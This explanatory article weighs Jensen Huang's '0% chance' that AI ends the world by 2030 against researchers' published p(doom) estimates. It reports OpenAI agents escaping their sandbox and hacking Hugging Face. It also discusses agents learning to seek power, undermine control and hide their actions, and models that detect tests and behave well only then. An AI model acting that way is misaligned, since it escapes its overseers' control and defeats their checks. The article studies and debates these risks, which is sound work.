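# Jensen Huang's "0% chance" that AI ends the world by 2030, compared with published risk estimates

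## What Huang said, and the warnings he was answering

Jensen Huang is a co-founder and the chief executive of Nvidia, the American company that designs the chips used by much of the AI industry. In September 2026 he told CBS News that there was a "0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world. He was responding to public warnings that AI could kill everyone within a few years. Several of the warnings came from people who build the most capable AI systems, and some of these people have given probabilities. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, at the AI company Anthropic. He puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

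People usually call such a number p(doom), short for "probability of doom". It is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, but people use the label for different events. Some mean extinction, the death of all humans, while others mean existential catastrophe, which also includes a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, even with billions of people still alive. Each estimate also has a horizon, the period it covers, such as "by 2030", "within a decade" or "by 2100", which speakers often leave unstated. Someone who says 0% may not disagree with someone who says 10%, if the first means extinction before 2030 and the second means existential catastrophe at any time this century.

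Huang has a large stake in the answer. Nvidia is the world's most valuable company and, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026), the top beneficiary of spending on AI infrastructure. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* raises the objection that he can sell more chips the more AI grows and the less governments restrict it. The same article quotes Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, who says Huang is "talking his own book" but considers him a genuine optimist. After the interview, Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026, and the board brought him back less than two weeks later, on 23 November, as Stanciuc reported in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (2026).

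### The warnings of early September

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model, in which it learns from enormous quantities of text. He accused both companies of racing towards "self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human ability and builds better versions of itself. In the post that drew the most attention, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...".

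That sentence is more guarded than much of the coverage suggested. Coxon was reporting what other people believe, he wrote "could", and he gave no probability. Someone who put the chance at one in a thousand could agree with the sentence, so only an estimate of zero contradicts him. On CNN the next evening, he told Anderson Cooper that he was scared by the prospect of AI making itself more intelligent, not by what the models could already do.

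When Zeteo collected the reactions two days later, the post had 24 million views, and current and former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had publicly backed it. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know his own probability of literal extinction, but he saw several ways AI could go poorly for humanity and found the pace frightening.

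Then, on 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 3,800-word essay proposing that developers slow the improvement of their models' capabilities so that safety research and oversight could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported the proposal within hours, and Elon Musk also agreed, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit*. Investors responded by selling, and Nvidia's shares fell 3.4% on Monday, 14 September.

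### The interview

In a CBS interview, Huang told Jo Ling Kent, the network's senior business and technology correspondent, "2030 is not going to be the end of the world," and then, "There is a 0% chance that's going to be the end of the world" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, Fortune). CBS released an excerpt on Friday 18 September and broadcast the full piece on Sunday 20 September, with a 46-minute version online.

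*黄仁勋专访火力全开* (小金牙, 2026), a Chinese account, gives the fullest record of the order of Kent's questions, which matters for interpreting Huang's answer. Kent began with the companies' calls for a slower pace and the whistleblowers' warning that humanity might die out within ten years. Huang called the ten-year warning completely wrong and overdramatic, but gave no probability. He also said that the underlying concern about safety was not wrong. Huang gave the 0% figure much later, after Kent reminded him that President Donald Trump had called the fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax and asked several times whether he agreed. Huang did not use that word himself. He questioned the motives of the people spreading the fear, then said that, whatever one called it, 2030 would not be the end of the world.

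So Huang rejected two claims, one about the next ten years and one about 2030, but gave a probability only for 2030. The list of key points at the top of the Chinese article merges the two and gives his estimate of the chance of extinction "within ten years" as zero. He might say so if asked, but the distinction matters because Hubinger's estimate is for a decade, and a person could accept it in full while thinking that nearly all of the danger lies after 2030.

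English-language reporters altered the sentence in other ways. In *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*, for Fox Business, Revell (2026) wrote of a "0% chance" that AI will end the world by 2030. Huang's sentence did not mention AI, though he undoubtedly meant it. He also named the year without saying "by", which, taken literally, ruled out only a world that ends during 2030. He clearly meant a deadline, since he was answering people who had set one.

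The deadline is less clear. At the time of the broadcast, 1 January 2030 was about 3.3 years away and 31 December 2030 about 4.3 years away, so using the later date lengthens the period by nearly a third. Coxon's phrase "the end of the decade" is also ambiguous, because it means the end of 2029 to most people and the end of 2030 to those who count decades from year one. Huang's denial is strongest if it covers the longer period, and the words "2030 is not going to be the end of the world" do seem to include the year itself.

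The change from "end of the world" to "catastrophe" is bigger. Hong quotes Huang exactly, but introduces the quotation by saying that Huang rejected predictions of an AI "catastrophe" by 2030. An engineered disease that killed fifty million people would be a catastrophe, but it would not end the world. Huang said nothing in that sentence about mass deaths short of extinction, attacks on power grids or hospitals, or job losses. He also did not mention loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. That omission matters most for anyone reassured by the 0% figure, because his prediction would hold even if people lost control in 2029 and any deaths came years later.

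Huang did not define "the end of the world". The fairest reading is probably that AI will not have killed everyone, or very nearly everyone, by the end of 2030. CBS's editors read him in much the same way. Their headline, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, refers to extinction, and the summary beneath it refers to predictions that AI could destroy humanity "in a few years".

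### Whether his view had hardened

On 19 September, between the excerpt and the broadcast, Dina (2026) argued in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, published in the technology publication The Next Web, that Huang had shifted. According to Dina, Huang had said weeks earlier only that apocalyptic predictions were "not grounded in science", a remark about evidence, and had advised companies to pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. Now he was putting the risk at zero and urging the industry to go as fast as it could.

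Huang made the earlier remarks on Monday 14 September at the All-In Summit, a Los Angeles conference run by the hosts of a technology and investing podcast. Scribner (2026), in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*, reported them for Axios that day, and The Next Web published its report the next morning. The CBS excerpt came four days after the summit. Huang may have changed his mind in that time, but "August" and "weeks ago" are the wrong dates for the earlier remarks, and they wrongly suggest that he gradually retreated from a more moderate view.

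Huang was not especially moderate at the summit either. Trump phoned him on stage and told the audience that "the whole thing is a hoax". PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump the president 'saw through' AI doomsaying* quotes Huang's reply, "you saw through all of that". The reports don't make clear how much of Trump's view he was endorsing, and in the same session he praised Coxon's "great courage" and said that organisations should take whistleblowers seriously. Scribner quotes him as advising companies to pause or pace "if they feel that their company is out of control". Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down, whereas Huang was telling companies that had lost control to stop and regain it, which is compatible with telling the rest to hurry.

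The other half of the contrast rests on an incomplete quotation. Huang told CBS that "we should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else", as Free Press Journal reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*, but in the full interview he also set a limit, "not faster than we should", and said that compromising safety "can't happen". Dina, who worked from the excerpt and acknowledged it, reports Huang's promise never to ship a product before it is ready, but still calls the new formula the opposite of the old advice. That description does not hold once the limit is included. Three days after the broadcast, Huang repeated a version of the old advice when he told the podcast host Ezra Klein that laboratories should not ship models they cannot control, as Dina reported in *'Don't ship the product'* (2026).

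Huang's earlier statements also suggest that his position did not harden only in September. In December 2025 the podcaster Joe Rogan asked him about the fear that humans would lose control and no longer be the planet's "apex species". Huang answered that it was "not going to happen" and then that it was "extremely unlikely". TweakTown, in the headline of *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang tells Joe Rogan*, turned this into a doomsday that is "never" going to happen, but "extremely unlikely" allows a small chance, and the question was about control, not extinction. By July 2026 he allowed no such chance, telling Axios at a factory opening in Fort Worth, Texas, that the idea that AI would be the end of humanity was "complete nonsense". He gave no date, so this was a broader denial than the one CBS broadcast two months later. On 10 September, two days after Coxon resigned, he suggested at a Goldman Sachs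 conference that companies with products to launch were using the talk about AI and cybersecurity to create demand.

If Huang's view hardened, it did so between December and July, but the two questions differ too much to tell whether it did.

The only new part of Huang's CBS interview was that he gave a figure of his own. Four days earlier, at the summit, he had objected to people putting specific figures on the chance of extinction or civilisational disaster because he thought such figures lacked a sufficient scientific basis, according to a Korean report by 황 (2026), *젠슨 황, 트럼프와 공개 통화⋯"AI 늦추는 전략은 잘못"*.

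## Huang's reasons for saying zero

Huang gave his reasons across three interviews, with CBS, with Ezra Klein on a New York Times podcast published on 23 September 2026, and with Bloomberg in October. He did not calculate his 0%, but together his reasons make a better case than the bare figure suggests. Most of them concern how companies make dangerous products safe, a subject he knows well.

### The lack of a scientific basis

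Klein asked Huang about Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped lead to today's AI and who puts the chance that AI causes societal collapse at 10% to 20%. Huang answered that the figure was "not grounded on science" and added, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific" (Scribner, *Enough predictions*, Axios, 2026). He had made the same complaint to CBS News about predictions of extinction within a few years. He also attacked the forecasters' track record, citing Hinton's old advice to stop training radiologists.

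In August, Hinton told CNN that estimates like his amount to a "wild guess", because there isn't enough evidence to calculate precise probabilities. He agrees with Huang that nobody has measured the risk but, unlike Huang, thinks a guess is worth stating.

If Huang is right that evidence is lacking, the risk is unmeasured, and a figure of 0% is as unsupported as one of 10%. He needs a further reason to get from "nobody knows" to "no chance". The most charitable explanation is that he is using an engineer's working rule, which gives no weight to a hazard until someone has shown how it would come about. Under that rule, saying 0% means deciding not to plan for the hazard. The rule works well for hazards that first appear as small failures, but badly for a disaster that can happen only once.

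### Software without a will

Klein then described the kind of system that worries many researchers, one that keeps getting smarter, pursues a reward, works for long periods and acts quickly in the digital world. *黄仁勋最新访谈* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese write-up of much of the conversation, reports that Huang objected to the word "relentless". He said that persistence implies willpower, and a computer has only electrical power. Programmers have talked for decades about spawning operating-system processes, killing them and putting them to sleep, and nobody took those processes for people. Huang sees an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, as software with an objective and a method of planning towards it. He sees several agents cooperating as distributed computing, which is also decades old.

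He treated recursive self-improvement, which Coxon said frightened him, in the same way. Software helps engineers design computers, the new computers run better software, and that software helps design the next computers. Agents now review their own work and save the methods that succeeded, and developers can use those records to train the next model. Huang accepted that this loop is real and getting faster. But he argued that businesses will not tolerate software that could change at any moment, so improvements will always have to go through a release process before they reach customers.

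This would answer the fear that machines will develop ambitions or grudges of their own, but not the more common fear that they could do damage without any. Huang's own account of agents supports the second fear. He told Klein that an agent takes the most direct route to its goal if people have specified the goal incompletely. The release process is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because an AI system that improves itself would do so inside the laboratory, before anyone decided whether to release it.

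### Safety as an engineering task

Much of the Klein interview concerned an accident of that kind. A group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform now owned by Nvidia where developers share AI models. Many people took the incident as a warning that developers were losing control.

According to Dina, Huang saw two engineering problems. One was containment, which means testing a system in isolation, usually in a closed computing environment called a sandbox, so that it cannot act on the outside world. The other was alignment, by which he meant forbidding software to pursue its goal in certain ways. Researchers usually use the term more broadly, to include whether a system has the right goal. Huang called talk of existential threats a "distraction". Ruberry (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*, reported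 that remark alongside the warnings that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were giving the United Nations at the time.

Klein asked what should happen if the laboratories do not know how to align their systems. Huang replied that they should not ship them. When Klein pointed out that OpenAI's agents were still experimental and had not been shipped, Huang said that the laboratory's engineers should find the root cause, work out a remedy and change their process. He considered this an ordinary engineering problem as long as they know what went wrong. But if the laboratories say they cannot contain their experiments, he said, "then I think the answer is that we have to shut the labs down", because "the cost to humanity" would be too great. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026) gives the full passage. Huang promised that Nvidia would also close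 if it ever lost control of what it was building.

In October, Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked Huang whether he would stop supplying chips to an irresponsible developer. "It's a hypothetical, but yes," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI* (2026). He said he would talk to the customer first, and stressed that Nvidia does not run other people's companies and can only partly judge how they use a general-purpose technology.

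This is the strongest part of Huang's case. He treats a failure as an event with a cause that people can find and remove, and commercial flying became so safe because people learned from crashes in this way. If AI works the same way, the risk should be low and should fall over time. But the method works only if the early failures are small enough to learn from and someone recognises a serious loss of control in time to act.

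Huang's promise to shut laboratories down is also hard to reconcile with 0%. He can evidently imagine a laboratory losing control, and a rule about shutting it down lowers the risk only to the extent that people follow it. To justify zero, he would have to be certain either that no laboratory will lose control before the end of 2030 or that someone will always shut it down in time if one does.

The laboratories' staff doubt that their employers can slow down alone, and more than 1,300 of them signed a letter describing intense competitive pressure not to. Huang disagreed, telling Klein, "These are companies with agency." He compared them to a car maker, which can always hold back a model it knows is unsafe. The comparison fits a company that knows its system is unsafe, but Klein's question about alignment concerned a laboratory that cannot tell whether its system is safe.

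Huang's preferred remedy is more AI. "We should accelerate the development of monitoring technologies, and AI is that monitor," he said in London. The reasoning is that only AI systems will be quick enough to watch other AI systems. If so, progress in AI need not make the world more dangerous, but the outcome would depend on whether the monitors improve faster than the systems they watch, and the argument does not guarantee that they will.

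### The comparison with chip design

Huang thinks AI laboratories should put more of their effort into verification. He told Klein that Nvidia puts about 20% of its effort into designing chips and about 80% into verification, while most AI laboratories put 80% into making their models more capable.

Verification means checking, largely by simulation, that a design meets its specification. Chip companies spend heavily on it because they cannot rewire a chip once it is made, so a mistake found late can mean throwing away the product. In Huang's account, it made sense for AI laboratories to spend nearly everything on improving their models for more than a decade, because the models were not yet useful. Now that the models have many users, he believes the laboratories have to change from research organisations into product engineering companies. He expects the 80/20 balance to flip, and said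 that the computing power used for evaluation could grow tenfold.

He also supported third-party safety auditors, one of the requests in the employees' letter, and compared them to the independent auditors who check companies' accounts.

On a fixed budget, the flip would cut spending on capability by three-quarters, from 80% of the total to 20%, which would slow the improvement of models considerably. To keep capability work at its present level, a laboratory would have to quadruple its budget. Huang's tenfold figure implies a budget between those two. If laboratories now spend the other 20% of their computing on evaluation, and evaluation grew tenfold to make up 80% of the total, the total would be 2.5 times what it is today and computing for capability would fall by three-eighths. Huang opposes an industry-wide slowdown, but on these numbers his advice would amount to one unless spending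 on computing rose at least fourfold, which would also be very good for Nvidia.

If the laboratories took Huang's advice, the risk would probably fall, though the comparison with chip design may overstate by how much. A chip can be checked against a detailed specification. Nobody has written an equally complete one for a general-purpose AI model, which people can ask to do almost anything, so more checking would not bring the same assurance. The comparison also supports Huang's advice more than his forecast. He thinks responsible engineering is about 80% verification, but he says most laboratories devote that share to capability. That is a reason to worry about the models they are building now, which matter most for a prediction about 2030.

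### Liability and the laws that already exist

Huang's next reason is that the law already punishes companies that release unsafe products, through civil claims for damages and possibly criminal charges. "I'm saying that we have lots of laws and regulations. Apply it," he told Klein. *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* (Roach, 2026) notes that he made clear he did not oppose regulation as such. A week earlier, he had said at Dreamforce, a technology conference in San Francisco, that AI needed no new laws, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he would cut off customers* (Dina, 2026).

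Liability is attractive because it does not depend on a regulator who understands AI. The company knows its product best, and the prospect of paying for damage gives it a reason to use that knowledge. A laboratory can also face a lawsuit long before anyone dies, for example if its agents break into another firm's computers.

But a company can lose only what it has. If a laboratory is worth $500 billion, an accident that causes $1 trillion of damage and one that causes $100 trillion cost its shareholders the same amount. Economists call a defendant who cannot pay in full "judgment-proof", and such a defendant has too little reason to guard against the worst outcomes. Extinction would leave no plaintiff and no court. Liability should make ordinary accidents rarer. It would also reduce the chance of extinction if extinction would result from the kind of failure that lawsuits discourage, but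 it does not justify putting that chance at zero.

Huang also accused the laboratories of trying to escape these laws. "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have," he said on CBS, as Hong reported, and he warned viewers not to let the "doomsday narrative" help them. He told Klein that chief executives wanted to be excused from antitrust and product liability law so that they could pace themselves, and that he had never heard such a request before.

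The antitrust half of the charge has some substance. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and an agreement to slow AI development can look like one. According to TechSpot, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI already face a lawsuit over such an agreement, which the plaintiffs call self-serving and designed to limit competition. Companies that want to slow down together therefore have an obvious reason to ask for antitrust protection. But permission to slow down together is much narrower than immunity for the harm a product does, and Huang invited people on CBS to "read between the lines", which suggests he was inferring the demand for immunity. Amodei's proposal also included independent evaluators and common safety standards, which would add to the companies' obligations.

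Even if Huang is right about what the laboratories want, that does not change the probability of extinction, because a company could want an exemption for selfish reasons whether the danger was imaginary or severe.

### The harm done by frightening people

Huang told Klein that predictions of doom "are hurtful" because young people who expect AI to take their jobs may not bother with college. He warned alarmists not to assume they were "doing a social good".

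He had made a similar argument in the spring. Ma (2026), in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*, quotes him as saying it would be "hurtful" to talk graduates out of software engineering if the United States then turned out to need more engineers than ever. Huang supported guard rails on AI in the same interview, but called it "ridiculous" to scare people into believing AI would threaten humanity's existence, destroy democracy or eliminate half of entry-level jobs. He cited data from the hiring site Indeed showing rising demand for software engineers, and his own estimate that AI had created more than half a million jobs in a few years.

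That evidence is about employment. It may well show that some job forecasts were wrong, and a student who gives up on programming because of them has a real grievance. But someone can reject the prediction that AI will replace programmers and still accept the prediction that AI will kill everyone.

The harm from warnings is worth weighing in any case, but how much it should count depends on the probability in dispute. A warning about a nonexistent danger does only harm. But if the danger is anywhere near Hubinger's 10% within a decade, a warning that helps people avoid it is well worth a shortage of engineers. Huang's argument from harm therefore works only for someone who already agrees with him that the risk is negligible.

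### Motives

On CBS, Huang said that it made no sense to him for these particular people to spread fear, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", but then said he did not know their motives. At the Goldman Sachs conference, Axios reported, he suggested that they wanted to sell security products. In May he attributed the gloomy predictions to vanity, saying that people who become chief executives can adopt a "God complex" and start to think they know everything. Another possible motive is the supposed wish for relief from the law.

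These explanations fit some of the people giving warnings better than others. A company about to sell security software gains from fear of hackers, and a leading laboratory might welcome a slowdown that kept its rivals behind. But Coxon had just quit his job when he wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and Hinton, who left Google in 2023, has no model to sell.

Huang's critics make the same kind of argument about him, because Nvidia has a stake in fast growth. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing an earlier podcast in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, called Huang an unreliable narrator who was "doubtless talking his agenda and book." Gordon, the Michigan professor who considers Huang sincere, thought he would be more credible if he acknowledged people's fears and explained specifically why they should be less afraid.

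Nvidia also has a financial interest in AI safety. Six days after the Klein interview, Hale (2026) reported in *Nvidia launches new AI safety program* that the company was introducing hardware and software safeguards to stop AI models escaping their sandboxes. Nvidia is also building a team to vet agents before customers deploy them, because it thinks a lack of trust now limits their use more than a lack of ability does. It has promised British universities $250 million worth of time on advanced computers over five years for AI safety research. Someone as suspicious as Huang was at the Goldman Sachs conference could say that Nvidia, too, benefits from a problem its products address. A kinder reading is that Nvidia is building these tools because it believes safety is an engineering task.

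Motives affect how much a listener can learn from what someone says. If Huang would have said 0% whether the true risk was nil or one in ten, his saying it should not change anyone's estimate. The same goes for a laboratory that would have issued its warning regardless. A listener can learn more from statements that go against the speaker's interests, and both sides have made a few. Amodei asked for a slowdown in the business his company depends on. Huang said he would cut off customers and close laboratories that buy his chips, although he gives up nothing by promising this as long as he believes he will never have to do it.

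## Estimates by AI researchers and laboratory leaders

People who build or study AI have given p(doom) figures ranging from just above zero to more than 95%. Journalists often repeat a figure without stating the event or period it refers to.

Hubinger gave the clearest figure, in a post on X about the death of all humans "within the next decade", a period that ends in September 2036. He gave only a lower limit of 10%, so his own estimate could be 11% or 60%. The day after the post, the BBC's *Newsnight* put the same figure to Hinton. According to *“AI教父”辛顿*, from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 (2026), Hinton thought 10% was not an unreasonable estimate, though nobody knew how to make a proper one, and said it would be foolish to put the chance at only 1%.

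Paul Christiano's estimates cover the shortest period. He led alignment at OpenAI, later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. In November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an AI takeover was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year" (*Paul Christiano*, 2026).

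For several other people, only second-hand figures are available. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) lists numbers for Amodei, Altman, Musk, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, but gives no time horizons or dates. She defines p(doom) as the probability of extinction, but the speakers may have meant something broader. TechSpot gives a single figure for Musk, a 20% chance that AI could destroy humanity, which Joe Rogan mentioned to Huang in December 2025. Yudkowsky also co-wrote *The Problem* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence. In it, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) report that MIRI's research leadership would put the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

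Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, told Australia's ABC in 2023 that he put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at about 20%. In October 2026 he and about 400 other scientists signed an open letter on AI models that can hack. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the signatories want an international body to set containment standards and record failures. Others give no number. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that he had no p(doom) because a number would imply a precision that does not exist, but that the risk was definitely "non-zero". LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told The Wall Street Journal in October 2024 that talk of AI soon threatening humanity was "complete B.S."

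| Speaker | Number | Event | Horizon | Date | Original source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | September 2026 | Post on X |
| Geoffrey Hinton | About 10% (10–20% in August) | AI kills all humans | About ten years, perhaps less | September 2026 | BBC *Newsnight* |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI Foundation board | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | AI takes over or disempowers humanity | One year | November 2026 | Patel's podcast |
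| Paul Christiano | 15% | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | Three years | September 2026 | His statement on joining the board |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | Extinction, in Shendruk's wording | None given | Undated | Second-hand, from Shendruk |
| Elon Musk | 20% | AI destroys humanity | None given | By December 2025 | Second-hand, from TechSpot |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | More than 0% | Extinction, in Shendruk's wording | None given | Undated | Second-hand, from Shendruk |
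| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | More than 80% | Extinction, in Shendruk's wording | None given | Undated | Second-hand, from Shendruk |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | More than 95% | Extinction, in Shendruk's wording | None given | Undated | Second-hand, from Shendruk |
| MIRI's research leadership | More than 90% | Extinction, if governments do not respond aggressively | None given | 2025 | *The Problem* |
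| Yoshua Bengio | About 20% | A catastrophic outcome | None given | 2023 | Interview with Australia's ABC |
| Jason Wolfe, OpenAI | Does not know | Literal extinction | None given | September 2026 | Post on X |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | No number, but "non-zero" | Catastrophe from AI | None given | July 2025 | Fridman's podcast |
| Yann LeCun | No number; dismisses the idea | AI threatens humanity | "Soon" | October 2024 | The Wall Street Journal |

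Nobody in the table gives an estimate for 2030. Christiano comes closest with a three-year estimate that ends in September 2029, before Huang's deadline, but his 15% is for losing control, which Huang's 0% does not cover. Hubinger's and Hinton's ten-year estimates run well past the deadline, and Altman's "more than 0%" contradicts Huang only if some of that risk falls before the end of 2030.

### Christiano's two estimates

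In the Semafor article *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reported Christiano's September warning without his numbers, which Christiano had put in a footnote. He called them a way of stating subjective beliefs and the rough size of the problem, and said he had no model that could produce precise or stable estimates.

Two months later, The Next Web put his new figure in the headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. His estimate may have more than doubled from the 4% he gave in September, since he pointed to new evidence of fast progress. But his words also fit an estimate that had barely changed, because 4% was already "more like" 10% than 1% if one compares risks by ratio. 10% is two and a half times as large as 4%, while 4% is four times as large as 1%.

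The November figure also allows for the possibility that companies slow down. Christiano said the risk would be "significantly more than" 10% if they went ahead at full speed, and in that case he saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. Patel summarises him as believing that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control such a system. Multiplying one-third by a rough 50% chance of failure gives about 17% for the year, which is consistent with Christiano's "significantly more than" 10%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, sums up the message as a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can, but gives no period for that figure.

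Christiano published estimates long before this year, including a 22% chance of an AI takeover overall, according to Longterm Wiki. If he still held that figure, the 15% in his September statement would mean that about two-thirds of the risk falls in the next three years.

### Hinton's "wild guess"

Accounts of Hinton's estimate give similar figures but describe different events, so the figure is ambiguous unless the event is specified. In an interview that Fortune covered, he gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI systems would take control from people, and called it a "wild guess". In July 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity at 20% within 20 years. He used the words "wild guess" again on CNN in August 2026. When Klein raised the figure with Huang the following month, Scribner described the event as societal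 collapse, while Constantin described it as AI wiping out humanity in the coming decades.

He has also given higher figures. Bensinger and colleagues quote him as saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%.

His views on timing have shifted more clearly. He told *Newsnight* that he once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now perhaps within ten. Readers could not infer this shift from his percentages alone, because a 20% risk over 20 years and a 10% risk over ten years are about the same per year.

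In the Fortune interview, he called the probability of a takeover "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%", which seems to be the claim he is willing to defend. In October he told The Guardian that he was not predicting anything specific, and compared the risk to a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, which nobody would board. The comparison does not depend on his estimate being accurate, since it would work just as well at 5%.

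The bus analogy assumes that people lose little by staying off the bus. Amodei, who also wants slower AI development, disputes that. In a CBS interview on 13 September, covered in 龙, *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, he said that his father died of hepatitis C when doctors could cure about 40% of patients, and that a drug raised the rate to 95% a few years later. He rejected a complete ban on superintelligence because it would mean giving up such advances.

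### The laboratory leaders

Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance of disaster is consistent with his criticism of "doomerism", since even the upper figure leaves a 75% chance of avoiding disaster. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called the belief that doom is inevitable "false and self-fulfilling" and said he believed deeply in humanity's ability to prevail. Nobody can compare his figure with Huang's without knowing which disaster he meant, and by when.

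He was no more exact in the September interview, when Jo Ling Kent began by asking him whether AI could really kill everyone in the near future. 龙 reports that he answered by talking about people who try to use Anthropic's models to develop biological weapons. He called the pace of progress a "warning sign" but said people did not need to panic or shut everything down.

Altman's "more than 0%" is even less informative, because it fits any estimate from one in a million to 90%. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), published by Axios, reported that days before Coxon resigned, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had said that AI was speeding into a scary, uncontrollable phase. Someone who believes that presumably puts the risk above one in a million.

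Shendruk lists Musk's estimate as 10–30%, which is consistent with the 20% that Rogan quoted. Hinton has said he agrees with Musk, though Hinton was talking about AI taking over and Rogan about the destruction of humanity.

### How the best-known figures became known

Journalists and social media users chose which of these estimates the public would hear, and they favoured alarming ones that included a number. By the time Zeteo collected the posts, Hubinger's had 40.2 million views, well above the count for the Coxon post he was endorsing. Wolfe was also alarmed but gave no probability, and his reply had 506,000 views. CBS News then put Hubinger's number in a headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

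Some reports misstated Hubinger's estimate. Shendruk, who was arguing that such numbers are meaningless, quoted Hubinger's post correctly but then described it as a more than 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity "by 2030". That date is about six years earlier than Hubinger's deadline, and it makes his estimate appear to contradict Huang directly when it does not. 凤凰网科技 attributed the figure to Coxon, who had not given one.

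These people are not a representative sample of the field. Most of those who spoke out in September were replying to a colleague's resignation, and researchers who thought the danger imaginary had less reason to join in. Anna Wang, who has worked at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, wrote that the fear was common among her peers, but she was describing people she knows. There may also be a bias in the other direction, since Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and express fear in private. Surveys, which put the same question to many researchers, are a better guide to how common these views are.

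### The argument behind the high numbers

People who give high estimates make largely the same argument, though they sometimes disagree about how likely each part is. The argument begins with how fast AI is improving. Amodei told CBS that progress was repeatedly doubling and had reached the point where the curve begins to steepen. Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month.

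Bensinger and colleagues see no reason for progress to stop once machines match people, and they use the game of Go as an example. Within a year, programs went from never having won a match against any human professional to never losing one against the strongest. Go suits computers unusually well, because a program can play millions of games against itself and the winner is always clear. A program can't practice running a company or a war this way, so the same leap there might take much longer.

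AI's growing role in AI research makes a short horizon plausible. Christiano cites OpenAI's prediction that it might have systems able to fully automate this research within 18 months. His own forecast ranges from several months to several years. After that, each improvement would produce more and better automated researchers, which would find the next improvement sooner. The process could stop if new ideas became harder to find or if the researchers ran out of computing power for their experiments. Christiano considers the evidence very uncertain, but thinks it suggests that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome both obstacles. In that case, he wrote, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the decade or so since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believes the result would be superintelligence.

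A very capable system is dangerous only if it does things people do not want. Developers train AI agents with reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for getting results, and Christiano thinks this could teach agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done whenever doing so earns more reward. Hinton's explanation does not require malice either. In Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, he warns that an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and controls more resources, and people can interfere with both.

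Developers could in principle catch such a system before it did harm. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher with more than fifteen years in the field argues that developers are losing this ability. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a model may behave well because it shares its developers' aims or because it has detected the test. Passing a test that cannot distinguish the two is weak evidence that the model shares those aims. This is a serious problem for Huang's plan to put 80% of the effort into verification, because running more of the same tests would not help. The researcher also doubts that Amodei's slower pace would be enough.

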